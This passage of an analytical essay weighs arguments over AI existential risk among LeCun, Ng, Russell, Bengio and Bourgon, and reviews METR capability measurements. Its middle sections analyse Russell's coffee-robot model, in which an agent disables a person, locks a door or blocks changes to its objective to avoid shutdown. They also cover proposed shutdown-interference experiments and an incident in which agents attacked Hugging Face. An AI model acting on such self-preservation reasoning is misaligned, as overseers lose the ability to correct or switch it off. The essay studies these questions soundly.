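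In June 2023 LeCun put the point more bluntly to the BBC, as Mogg reported in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He called the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" and the idea that a superintelligent system would escape control "preposterously ridiculous". He said that if people realised a system was unsafe, they would simply not build it.

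### The robot that fetches coffee

Critics of both arguments reply that a system with an ordinary goal may acquire dangerous instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help it achieve the ordinary one. Almost any task is easier for a machine if it stays switched on, has more money or computing power, and keeps people from interfering. So a machine that plans well enough may protect itself and gather resources even if it has no survival instinct, emotions or interest in power for its own sake.

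Russell raised this with LeCun and Zador in a public online discussion of their article, where Bengio and others also took part. His example was a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. He described it as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to new states with known probabilities, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. A person nearby may switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and there is a button that disables the person.

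Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the probability that the person switches the robot off. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, and doing so carries no penalty, its expected reward is 1. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Nobody put hatred or ambition into the robot, and Russell called the result a simple mathematical observation.

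Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because others will retaliate or will have built robots to protect themselves. LeCun objected that no sane engineer would leave out a term that penalises harming people, any more than a carmaker would leave out the brakes. Both objections are easy to include in the calculation. The table gives the robot's expected score for each choice if p is 1 per cent.

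| Situation | Leaves the person alone | Disables the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russell's original case | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 30 per cent chance that retaliation stops the robot | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 per cent chance that retaliation stops the robot | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| No retaliation, but a penalty of 100 for harming people | 0.99 | −99 |

Zador's objection is a good reason not to fear weak robots, which would probably lose the fight, but it offers less and less protection as robots get better at avoiding retaliation. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could just put a force field around its off switch and leave humans in peace. Russell replied that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid, and he called the idea of armed protector robots terrifying.

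LeCun's penalty solves the problem as Russell stated it. Whether it solves the general problem depends on what else the robot can do. The robot might lock the kitchen door to keep the person from reaching the switch, which harms nobody and restores the expected score to 1.00. The engineers can add a term about doors, and LeCun said they would have to be incompetent not to provide a way of adding terms. He thought machines would be much easier to govern than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas parents and legislators have to rely on lessons and punishments.

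However, a planner evaluates the future by its current objective. If it predicts that engineers will add a term that makes it fetch less coffee, that change is a bad outcome by that objective, so it has the same reason to prevent the change as it had to prevent the shutdown. Engineers may be able to design around this too, but they have to do so before the machine becomes good at preventing such changes.

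LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on, so anyone can turn it off. This is right, and it supports giving machines small tasks with a definite end. It doesn't help with a goal like making as much money as possible on the stock market, another participant's example, because that task is never finished. LeCun also held that a second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power, which is a strong claim about machines that nobody had built.

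He also said that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, citing the orangutan as evidence. This argument has some merit. In Russell's original case, the robot gains only 0.01 by disabling the person. A perfect maximiser would act on any gain, but a trained network pursues its goals only roughly and might never learn to act on one this small. Russell proved that resisting is the best policy in his model, but not that training would produce a machine that finds the best policy. Only experiments can show how often it does.

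LeCun argued that people correct bad objectives, and gave the example of his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years before and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that the example proved his own point, since clever people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought this unremarkable, because side effects appear and people fix them. The episode shows that each was partly right. The makers of a system can get its objective wrong at enormous scale, and they can correct it afterwards if the system does not prevent it.

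Bengio, who mostly moderated rather than taking sides, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting machines' values right, whereas Russell would not accept even the remaining risk when everyone's existence was at stake. Bengio thought in 2019 that people might well solve the problem, but he already worried about loopholes and thought that more powerful systems would leave people less time to react. LeCun replied to such worries that without even the beginnings of a design for autonomous machines, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with that line.

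### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark, the co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the Munk Debates motion, "Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat".

LeCun argued that there was no such threat because people would solve the problem of control. He believed he knew roughly how to build a subservient machine with human-level ability, and he expected good people with good machines to stop bad people with bad ones. Bengio and Tegmark argued that people had to admit the threat in order to solve it. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, compared this to the danger of fire in a city. An outside observer can say that fire is no great problem because fires rarely spread, but they rarely spread partly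 because the head of the fire brigade thinks about the danger constantly.

Byrnes, who favoured the motion, traced most of his disagreement with LeCun to the subservient design. He expected it to produce machines that pursue their own interests with no regard for people, and if that is so, there will be no good machines to police the bad ones. Mitchell thought that dangerous AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future, and that talk of it distracted people from misinformation and bias. Byrnes suspected that she also expected intelligent machines to have common sense. He replied that the phrase covers both knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and being moved by moral thoughts, such as that it is wrong to murder a friend. Some sociopaths have plenty of factual common sense but very little of the moral kind.

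Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an online analysis. After the second vote, Munk Debates (2023) announced that 3 per cent had changed their opinions, while Global Nerdy, a technology blog, put the opponents' gain at 4 points, so the final split was about 64 to 36 or 63 to 37. LeCun and Mitchell won because the rules reward the side that gains votes, but nearly two thirds of the audience still thought that AI posed an existential threat.

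### How to test the claim

Andreessen called the other side unscientific. He asked what its testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, and he complained that the usual answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!" Byrnes answered a similar demand from Mitchell by imagining that astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching. Nobody would have a validated model of what the fleet would do, he argued, yet nobody would call the danger negligible. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because everyone in it can see the fleet, whereas the dispute about AI is partly over whether any comparable threat is approaching.

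Russell's robot example gives a better answer to Andreessen's questions. People can test the mechanism that is supposed to lead to extinction, though not extinction itself. The prediction is that a capable system will interfere with its own shutdown if shutdown would keep it from finishing its task, unless its makers have done something to prevent this.

An experimenter could give an agent a long task, let it discover that somebody is about to switch it off, and leave it some means of preventing that. The experimenter should not tell it to survive or to finish at any cost, because then it would only be following orders. Researchers have since run experiments of this general kind, but interpreting the results requires comparing different conditions. In one version, the shutdown comes after the agent has finished. If the agent interferes only when the task is incomplete, it is behaving as Russell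 predicted. If it interferes just as often afterwards, there is some other cause, perhaps imitation of the many stories in which a computer resists being shut down. Such imitation can still do damage, but the remedy may be different. The experimenter can also vary the chance of shutdown, and block the agent's first method to see whether it finds another.

Andreessen's claim gains support if capable agents let people switch them off, even mid-task, without being specially trained to do so. It fails if they find varied ways to prevent shutdown so that they can complete their tasks. If he replied that this is only code running and that nothing in the machine wants anything, then no behaviour could count against his claim, and it would fail the test he set for the other side.

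That result is compatible with LeCun's claim, because he said only that makers could remove such behaviour. Evidence against him would be interference that persists after serious efforts to train it away or design it out, or that returns in unfamiliar situations, particularly if more capable systems interfere more. If the interference disappears and stays away as the systems improve, he was right. Neither result would show how dangerous the machines are, since an agent may try to prevent its own shutdown and be very bad at it.

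## Andrew Ng's case: safety comes from testing, repair and an off switch

Ng expected people to make AI safe the way they have made most technology safe, by trying it out, finding what goes wrong and fixing it. If that failed, he thought, somebody could still turn the computers off. His argument didn't rely on a new kind of machine, as LeCun's did, or on a theory about whether software can have goals, as Andreessen's did. He made it in April 2023 and was still making it in October 2026, though by then he sounded less sure that the work was nearly done.

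### Release, watch, repair

In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng said that a lot of technology "just isn't perfect the first time". He said its makers should therefore start with a contained release to limit the damage, widen it gradually, watch for harmful cases and develop solutions to them. He gave a self-driving car that kills people as an example of an irresponsible release. LeCun described the same process and added that if a small trial reveals real rather than imagined harm, the maker withdraws the product and corrects it while research continues.

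Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines and first offers it to 200 patients at one clinic, where a nurse reads every answer. In the second week she notices that it recommends adult doses for children. The engineers fix the fault, rerun all the old questions to check that the fix broke nothing else, and extend the trial to ten clinics. They then find a rarer fault, in which the assistant confuses two drugs with similar names. By the time a million people use the assistant, the engineers have fixed the common faults, and the remaining ones are so rare that the first 200 patients probably wouldn't have run into them.

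The routine works here because the nurse can recognise a wrong dose, a wrong answer harms at most a few people, and the company is willing to wait for the repair. Ng knew that faults often go unnoticed. He told the senators in December 2023 that YouTube had for years tuned its recommendations to keep people engaged, while its employees were mostly unaware that this amplified hateful content. The public had learned of many such problems from whistleblowers, journalists and academics, or by luck. Ng therefore wanted a law requiring large platforms to share information with government agencies, researchers and the press. His routine needs such a law, or something like it, so that engineers learn of the faults they have to repair.

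Ng gave computer security as one example of repair outpacing harm. He argued that if AI makes software flaws easier to find, defenders gain because they can patch them. He made an exception for unequal opponents, such as a hostile state using advanced AI to attack a regional bank that has nothing comparable. LeCun gave an example in which better AI provided the repair. Language models of a different type from ChatGPT had let social networks detect hate speech in most of the world's languages, which he said had been impossible five years earlier.

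Ng also thought that a product's risk grows with its audience, so he wanted stricter rules for a chatbot with 100 million users than for a research project with 100 testers. This makes sense for misinformation or bad medical advice, because each additional user adds a little to the total harm. It works poorly for a system with dangerous capabilities, which could cause damage during a test, before it has any users.

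Ng also drew optimism from history. In *Existential Risk?*, his letter of June 2023, he endorsed Andreessen's point that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, and recommended a website that collects old examples, including warnings that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. The fears about AI felt similar to him, though more intense and shared by prominent scientists. The website's collection can't be used to estimate how often alarms are false, because it leaves out the justified ones. Ng partly allowed for this in December, when he granted that the internet and social media had brought serious harms along with their benefits.

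The same letter cites the computer scientist Christopher Manning. In Ng's summary, Manning pointed to a large, quiet majority of AI researchers who build useful software, do not share the fear of extinction and believe the risks can be mitigated. Manning agreed with Ng's conclusion, but reporting what most researchers believe doesn't explain how they would mitigate the risks.

### Why a virus needs containment and a server doesn't

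Several supporters of the pause cited a precedent from biology. In 1975, scientists halted some of their own work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and met at the Asilomar conference to draw up voluntary safety guidelines. When the pause letter appeared, the radio programme Science Friday recalled the conference and named Paul Berg and Maxine Singer as the people behind it.

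Ng thought that Asilomar had been right about DNA but was the wrong model for AI. Some of the biologists had been working with monkey viruses and could have created a disease that escaped and infected people. Even the most powerful government cannot shut off a pathogen once it is out. Ng thought an AI escape was implausible for decades, if not centuries. He also said that a government could pass a law making companies shut down their servers, which he called "another strong defense".

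A virus spreads using the bodies of the people it infects, while a large AI model needs expensive chips and electricity that somebody has to provide. This is a good reason to treat the two differently as long as the model stays on its maker's machines. But Ng also supported publishing models for anyone to download. In the April conversation he called Meta's release of its LLaMA model "a great thing", and LeCun expected useful models to run on modest hardware before long, possibly on phones. In his Senate statement, Ng said he expected open-sourcing AI to be a good way of making it safe. Once thousands of people have copies, a government can no longer turn the model off by ordering one company to act, and in that respect the model is more like a virus. Ng could fairly answer that more people would look for its faults and repair them, as happens with open-source software. However, a repaired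 version protects only the people who install it, and a criminal would keep the old one.

Switching off an AI system also doesn't undo harm it has already helped cause, such as the release of a pathogen. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, a newsletter written the week after the Senate forum, Ng (2023) called deliberate misuse the main catastrophic risk that deserved more study. He doubted that AI would help an attacker much, since an attack involves planning, experiments, manufacturing and release. If AI speeds up only a step that makes up 10 per cent of the effort, at least 90 per cent remains. He also told the senators that most of the biologists he had consulted thought a bioweapon would still be hard to build, and that there would probably be a warning first, when drug companies began to produce numerous cures quickly and cheaply.

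Ng suggested keeping hard-to-find dangerous knowledge out of the training data, if models were found to be exposing any, and requiring companies that manufacture biological organisms to screen their customers more carefully. Both precautions would have to be in place before an attack, so for this risk he favoured something closer to Asilomar than to releasing systems and repairing them.

Somebody also has to decide to use the off switch in time. The law Ng had in mind takes months to pass. A company can act within minutes, but Bengio feared that it might not want to.

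### Asking GPT-4 to destroy humanity

Ng was confident that existing models were safe, and he tested this by trying to get GPT-4 "to kill us all". Developers can give GPT-4 functions, which are commands that the model may choose to call. Ng gave it one that would supposedly start a global nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans were the biggest cause of them, to see whether it would wipe out humanity to achieve its goal. He made "numerous attempts" with different wordings, but the model never called the function. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

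Ng had told the model that it had such a function and watched whether it used it. Thubron, in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*, reported instead that Ng had asked the model for the function and for ways to kill everyone. That would have been a less interesting test, because it would only have shown what the model would write.

The result counts against the familiar story in which a machine takes a harmless goal literally and pursues it by monstrous means. Ng had left GPT-4 a huge loophole of the kind that worried Bengio, and the model never used it.

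How much this proves depends partly on the number of attempts, which Ng didn't give. A single call would have shown that the model could make one, but refusals can only put an upper limit on how often it might. If n independent attempts produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. With 50 attempts, the rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, and Ng would have needed about 3,000 to bring the limit down to one in 1,000. These limits also assume that the attempts are independent, which variations on one prompt, written by one person, hardly are.

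More attempts would still have tested only an easy case. Starting a nuclear war is an unusually obvious harm, the model had harmless alternatives, and, unlike Russell's coffee robot, it did not face being switched off before finishing its task.

From the test and his general experience of these models, Ng concluded that the chance of AI wiping people out by accident, while pursuing an innocent but badly specified goal, seemed "vanishingly small". That was a reasonable conclusion about GPT-4. But he was also talking about AI in general, and he needed some reason to think future systems would behave as well as GPT-4 had.

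### One in ten million

Participants in the Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023 were clearly divided over how large the risk was, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Senator Todd Young told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he wanted a method for measuring them. Ng offered the Fermi estimate, in which one lists the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimates the probability of each and multiplies the results. He worked through an example for extinction by a rogue AI within 100 years.

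| Step | Ng's estimate | His reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 | Today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm |
| Other leading AI systems neither raise the alarm nor stop it | Less than 1 in 100 | Companies, universities and others are getting better at identifying AI risks |
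| The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone | Less than 1 in 100 | Killing every human is very hard, and the weapons that might do it have safeguards |

The product, which rests on three personal guesses, is 1 in 10 million. People who attribute that figure to Ng are quoting him correctly, but they should add that he called the calculation hypothetical, admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable and said that a more rigorous study would produce a better number. He believed that the true risk was vanishingly small, and remarked that at this rate AI would be expected to cause human extinction in about a billion years. That arithmetic is correct if the risk is the same in every century, which seems an odd assumption about a technology that changes every few months.

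Multiplying the estimates is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If a system has gone rogue and all the other leading systems have failed to notice or stop it, it is probably exceptionally capable, and more likely than most to gain access to dangerous weapons. Companies also train their leading systems by similar methods on similar text, so the systems that are supposed to raise the alarm may share the fault. Someone worried about these problems might put the three steps at 10, 20 and 10 per cent. Those numbers are invented and no better founded than Ng's, but they give a probability of 1 in 500, which is 20,000 times his figure.

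Still, the exercise helps two people find the step on which they disagree. Ng and his critics disagree mostly about the first step, where he used the good behaviour of 2023's models as evidence about every leading system of the following century. He asked the government to pay agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to make better estimates, which was sensible whatever the answer turned out to be.

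Ng gave another reason to distrust high estimates of AI risk, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about a future tsunami picture one and tend to overestimate the danger. This tendency may well explain why some estimates are too high, but it doesn't show what the right estimate is.

### Bourgon's objection: some errors cannot be repaired

Malo Bourgon, who spoke at the same forum, heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. A central point of *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) was that general AI systems would be different: "We can't just use the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years." Like Russell, he argued that developers did not understand the systems they were training. He added that once machines match people at a task,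 they usually go on to surpass them, as they did at chess. He argued that if developers built smarter-than-human AI with anything like their 2023 understanding, they would lose control of it, and the most likely result would be human extinction. He agreed with Ng that the systems of the time posed no such threat.

Bourgon's written statement didn't explain exactly how the playbook would fail, but the reason follows from the outcome he feared, since people can learn from a disaster only if some of them survive it and are still in charge. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, made the point more fully with the example of space probes. The engineers of the Viking 1 lander had a way to correct mistakes after launch, but they couldn't use it to fix a fault in the correcting machinery itself, and nobody could reach the lander to repair it. Ng's off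 switch is also correcting machinery. While it works, people can stop a faulty system and take their time repairing it, so the fault that matters most is one that stops them from using the switch.

The total risk depends on how fast people learn. Suppose, for illustration, that the first generation of a powerful technology carries a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible failure. The table gives the chance of at least one such failure after 5, 10 and 50 generations.

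| Risk per generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves every generation | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Halves every ten generations | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| Stays at 1 per cent | 5% | 10% | 39% |

If each generation is twice as safe as the one before, nearly all the risk comes from the first few generations, and the total never goes much above 2 per cent. If the risk stays at 1 per cent per generation, the total reaches about 39 per cent after 50 generations, even though each one looked fairly safe. The middle row is the awkward one for Ng's case, because engineers find and fix problems throughout, as he recommends, and the total is still seven times as high as in the top row.

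The risk falls only if people can learn about irreversible failures from the reversible ones that come first. Several researchers think they can, and commenters on Yudkowsky's post collected their arguments. Paul Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments and from trial and error. Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are any good at it, and Joe Carlsmith suggested that people might catch systems trying to take over and learn from that. These arguments defend Ng's routine better than any he gave himself. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never denied that people would learn something from early failures, but doubted that they would learn enough, because the lessons of controlling a weak system may not apply to a much stronger one. Nobody on either side could put a number on how well the lessons carry over, and choosing a row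 of the table requires that number.

Ng didn't directly answer this objection in his Senate statement. He came closest when he wrote that most arguments for extinction "boil down to 'it could happen'", and that he could no more prove AI harmless than prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us. It would be unfair to make anyone prove a negative, but Bourgon wanted developers to wait for a broad scientific consensus that it was safe to go ahead, not for proof. That standard is very demanding, but evidence could in principle meet it.

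Ng's other answer, in the second step of his estimate, is that the remaining AI systems would notice the rogue one and stop it. This could work, perhaps faster than people could act, but people would then be relying on some AI systems to control others, and the controlling systems would already have to be trustworthy. Bourgon's case has a gap as well. He wrote that loss of control "will result", but he supported this mostly with general considerations, such as the harm that humans have done to less intelligent species. These are reasons to worry, but they hardly justify treating loss of control as certain.

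Ng and Bourgon both thought that people could control AI through the computers it needs. Ng spoke of the power to shut down servers as something governments already had. Bourgon wanted to make that power dependable by having governments register advanced chips, track where they were and gather them into a limited number of monitored data centres.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, took a position between them at the forum. *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023) compared the alarm about AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought stopping the physicists would have been a mistake. She shared Ng's dislike of exaggerated warnings but did not use his argument about repair or an off switch. Because policymakers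 could not tell which experts were right, she proposed an institute that would look for signs of general AI and prepare a plan for its arrival. Such an institute would help people who rely on trial and error, since they need to know when errors are about to become much more harmful.

### The comparison with aviation

By October 2026 Ng had a new comparison, with aeroplanes. He told a conference in New Delhi that nobody controls them perfectly, but that engineers had made them safer and safer by repeatedly finding and fixing problems (NDTV Profit, 2026). "We are now in the middle of that process with AI," he added. The previous July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face. Ng described what had gone wrong as engineering problems to be solved, and credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents much more seriously since.

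In 2023 he had called the existing systems "quite safe". His later claim that engineers are in the middle of making AI safe is more modest, since engineers halfway through making aircraft safe must still expect some to crash.

Russell had used aviation to argue the opposite, because aircraft engineers understand the parts they work with. The comparison also depends on the size of the accidents. A plane crash can kill everyone on board, but it leaves other aircraft and nearly all the engineers unharmed, so investigators can find the cause and airlines can fix it across their fleets. The attack on Hugging Face fits Ng's account to the extent that people survived it, studied it and began to make repairs. But it isn't evidence of how bad the worst failure would be. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash remains useful, whereas AI companies replace their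 leading models within months, and a repair for one model may not be right for the next.

Ng also argued in New Delhi that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to gain publicity, impress investors and persuade regulators to block freely available competitors. Bourgon had rejected this sort of explanation in May, when Greenberg (2026) interviewed him for *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* He pointed out that the heads of the companies had voiced these fears before they took their current jobs, and he doubted that anyone had ever promoted a product by saying it might kill everybody. Ng may be right about some companies' motives, but a company can profit from a well-founded fear as easily as from an unfounded one, so its motives are weak evidence about the risk.

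Ng's last comparison was with a hammer. If somebody dents a wall with one, nobody blames the hammer, and he warned that businesses would be tempted to say "my rogue AI did it". The hammer is a less apt comparison than the aeroplane, because AI systems still need engineering to "corral" them, as Ng put it, and a hammer doesn't. He has a good point about responsibility, though. A company that must pay for the damage its agents do has a strong reason to look for faults before its customers find them. This works less well for a disaster whose damages would far exceed what the company could pay.

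## Were systems of human ability decades away, and did they need a new design?

Ng's routine of release and repair takes time, and in April 2023 he and LeCun both thought there was plenty of it. They made these claims in their conversation that month:

- Ng expected perhaps 30 to 50 more years of progress before "some sort of AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any intellectual work a person can, though definitions vary.)
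- LeCun had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within "the next few decades", but he said that this was not close.
- He said that language models "can't really plan" and only reproduce plans they have stored.
- He said that simply scaling up autoregressive models would not produce human intelligence, even if companies trained them on more than text.
- As signs of how far off it was, he listed things machines still could not do, such as drive a car entirely by themselves, clear a dinner table and load a dishwasher.

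### Why the distance mattered

Ng argued against the pause on the grounds that AGI was still far off. He said it was hard to see what good it would do, on a 50-year journey, to stop for half a year before the remaining 49 and a half. Six months is 1 per cent of 50 years, but if AGI were four years away it would be an eighth of the time left, and much more useful to anyone writing safety rules. LeCun's comparison with seat belts also depends on AGI being far off, because discussing seat belts would not be premature if the first cars were already leaving the factory.

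Both men estimated how far away a machine that equals people at everything was. But a machine could be dangerous long before that, for example if it were very good at breaking into computers, even if it couldn't cook. Even if AGI were 50 years away, that would only partly justify their confidence.

### From minutes to a working week

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, records how long they take, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

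P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 48-hour one. The horizon describes how hard a task the agent can do, but the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

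| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week, on a new set of tasks |

These estimates are imprecise. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks that January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In March it corrected a calculation error that had made recent models look somewhat better than they were. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR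 added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

So it matters little whether Mythos Preview's true figure was 16 hours or 30, but the overall growth does matter. Even 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, is about 90 times GPT-4's figure, and the two models came out less than three years apart.

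METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months. The original paper had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours, about a working week, near the top of her range.

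### Benchmarks and office work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with full instructions and results that a computer can usually mark. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who knows the project. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

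Companies' own records show the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. So OpenAI's agents were failing more than half of its half-day tasks when METR credited the company's best public model with a time horizon of a week.

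In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that the benchmark charts badly exaggerate what AI can do at work, and that the exaggeration is growing. He points out that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents can complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts would predict.

Naam seems right about how reliable agents are, but the rate of improvement is harder to judge, since success on OpenAI's longest tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Low reliability and fast improvement are compatible if agents are starting to manage hard tasks some of the time while remaining unreliable at easier ones. A manager who wants to leave agents to work unattended needs the 80 per cent figure, or a stricter one. A lower success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because only one attempt has to succeed.

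### Can language models plan?

In ordinary speech, planning means working out a series of steps to a goal in an unfamiliar situation. LeCun uses the word more narrowly, to mean that a machine predicts the results of several possible actions and compares how well each result meets its objective.

Language models now plan in the ordinary sense. METR's long tasks typically resemble debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals new faults. A model can't complete them by following a stored plan, because nobody knows in advance which faults will appear.

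Puzzles more directly test the ability to chain steps together. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model by having it answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers report much higher performance on tasks that need several steps in a row. These include look-ups in which each answer leads to the next question, and the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case.

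A model might do well on familiar kinds of puzzles partly because its developers trained it on similar ones, so these results are weaker evidence of planning than the long tasks are. But a model that could only recall stored plans would struggle with both.

LeCun's claim fairly described GPT-4, which managed tasks of a few minutes, but he was wrong to present it as a limit on what language models could do. It is unclear whether anything inside these models resembles the search he describes, because high scores alone can't show how a model arrived at its answers.

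### Reasoning models: same design or new one?

A defender of LeCun would object that the models of 2026 are not the kind he was talking about. Since late 2024, companies have trained what they call reasoning models. They start with an ordinary language model and give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as an equation or a program that must pass certain tests. The model writes out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. If the answer is right, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make similar working more likely. This is reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, but the reward comes from correct answers rather than people's preferences. After enough of this training, the working contains checks, corrections and fresh starts.

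The model still produces all of this autoregressively, one word at a time. By LeCun's formula of July 2023, if each word had a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the answer, a model that wrote 10,000 words of working would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. In practice, more working usually improves the answer, because the model can correct earlier mistakes as it goes. LeCun's argument from the formula, that autoregressive models "are doomed", has therefore failed.

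*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. METR's figure for the same model, with written reasoning, is about a week. The two groups used different tasks, so the ratio is very rough, but written reasoning clearly contributes a great deal. The underlying network has improved as well. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected horizons without written reasoning to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

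LeCun's supporters can count all this as a success for him. He said that scaling alone would not be enough and that it was "going to take a lot more than that", and companies did add a lot more, including reinforcement learning, long chains of thought, tools and better memory. His critics can reply that he also told people not to expect future systems to share ChatGPT's design, and the best systems of 2026 still do, because all these additions work through an autoregressive network.

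Each side is thinking of a different claim he made. His claim about scaling alone is plausible, and companies have acted as if it were true, but it is undecided because no system has yet reached human intelligence. His claim that a new design was necessary has fared worse. Models built on the old design have gone much further in mathematics and software than he led people to expect, though the claim is still undecided for physical skills and for work that takes judgment.

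The claim that a new design was needed matters more to the argument about control than the claim about timing. LeCun promised safety by construction only for a machine with built-in objectives and guardrails, and a chain of thought is not an objective or a guardrail.

### Cars and dishwashers

LeCun's examples from the physical world were accurate in April 2023. He argued that AI could not be close to human intelligence because there were no "level 5" cars, which can drive anywhere a person can, in any conditions. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, he said, whereas language models had trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. Ng, who had once worked on a robot that loaded dishwashers, admitted that he had been too optimistic about both that task and self-driving cars.

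Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its cars drive only in areas the company has prepared for, which makes them level 4, so LeCun's level 5 still doesn't exist. Robots have loaded dishwashers in filmed company demonstrations, but that doesn't show they could do it in any kitchen. His statement that machines could not do these things was true in 2023 and is still mostly true.

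His conclusion from it is weaker. He himself attributed the pattern to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and writing are often easier for machines than chores a ten-year-old can do. If that is so, slow progress on chores is a poor guide to how soon machines will match people at mathematics or programming, which an agent can do through a computer without needing hands.

### What LeCun said in the autumn of 2026

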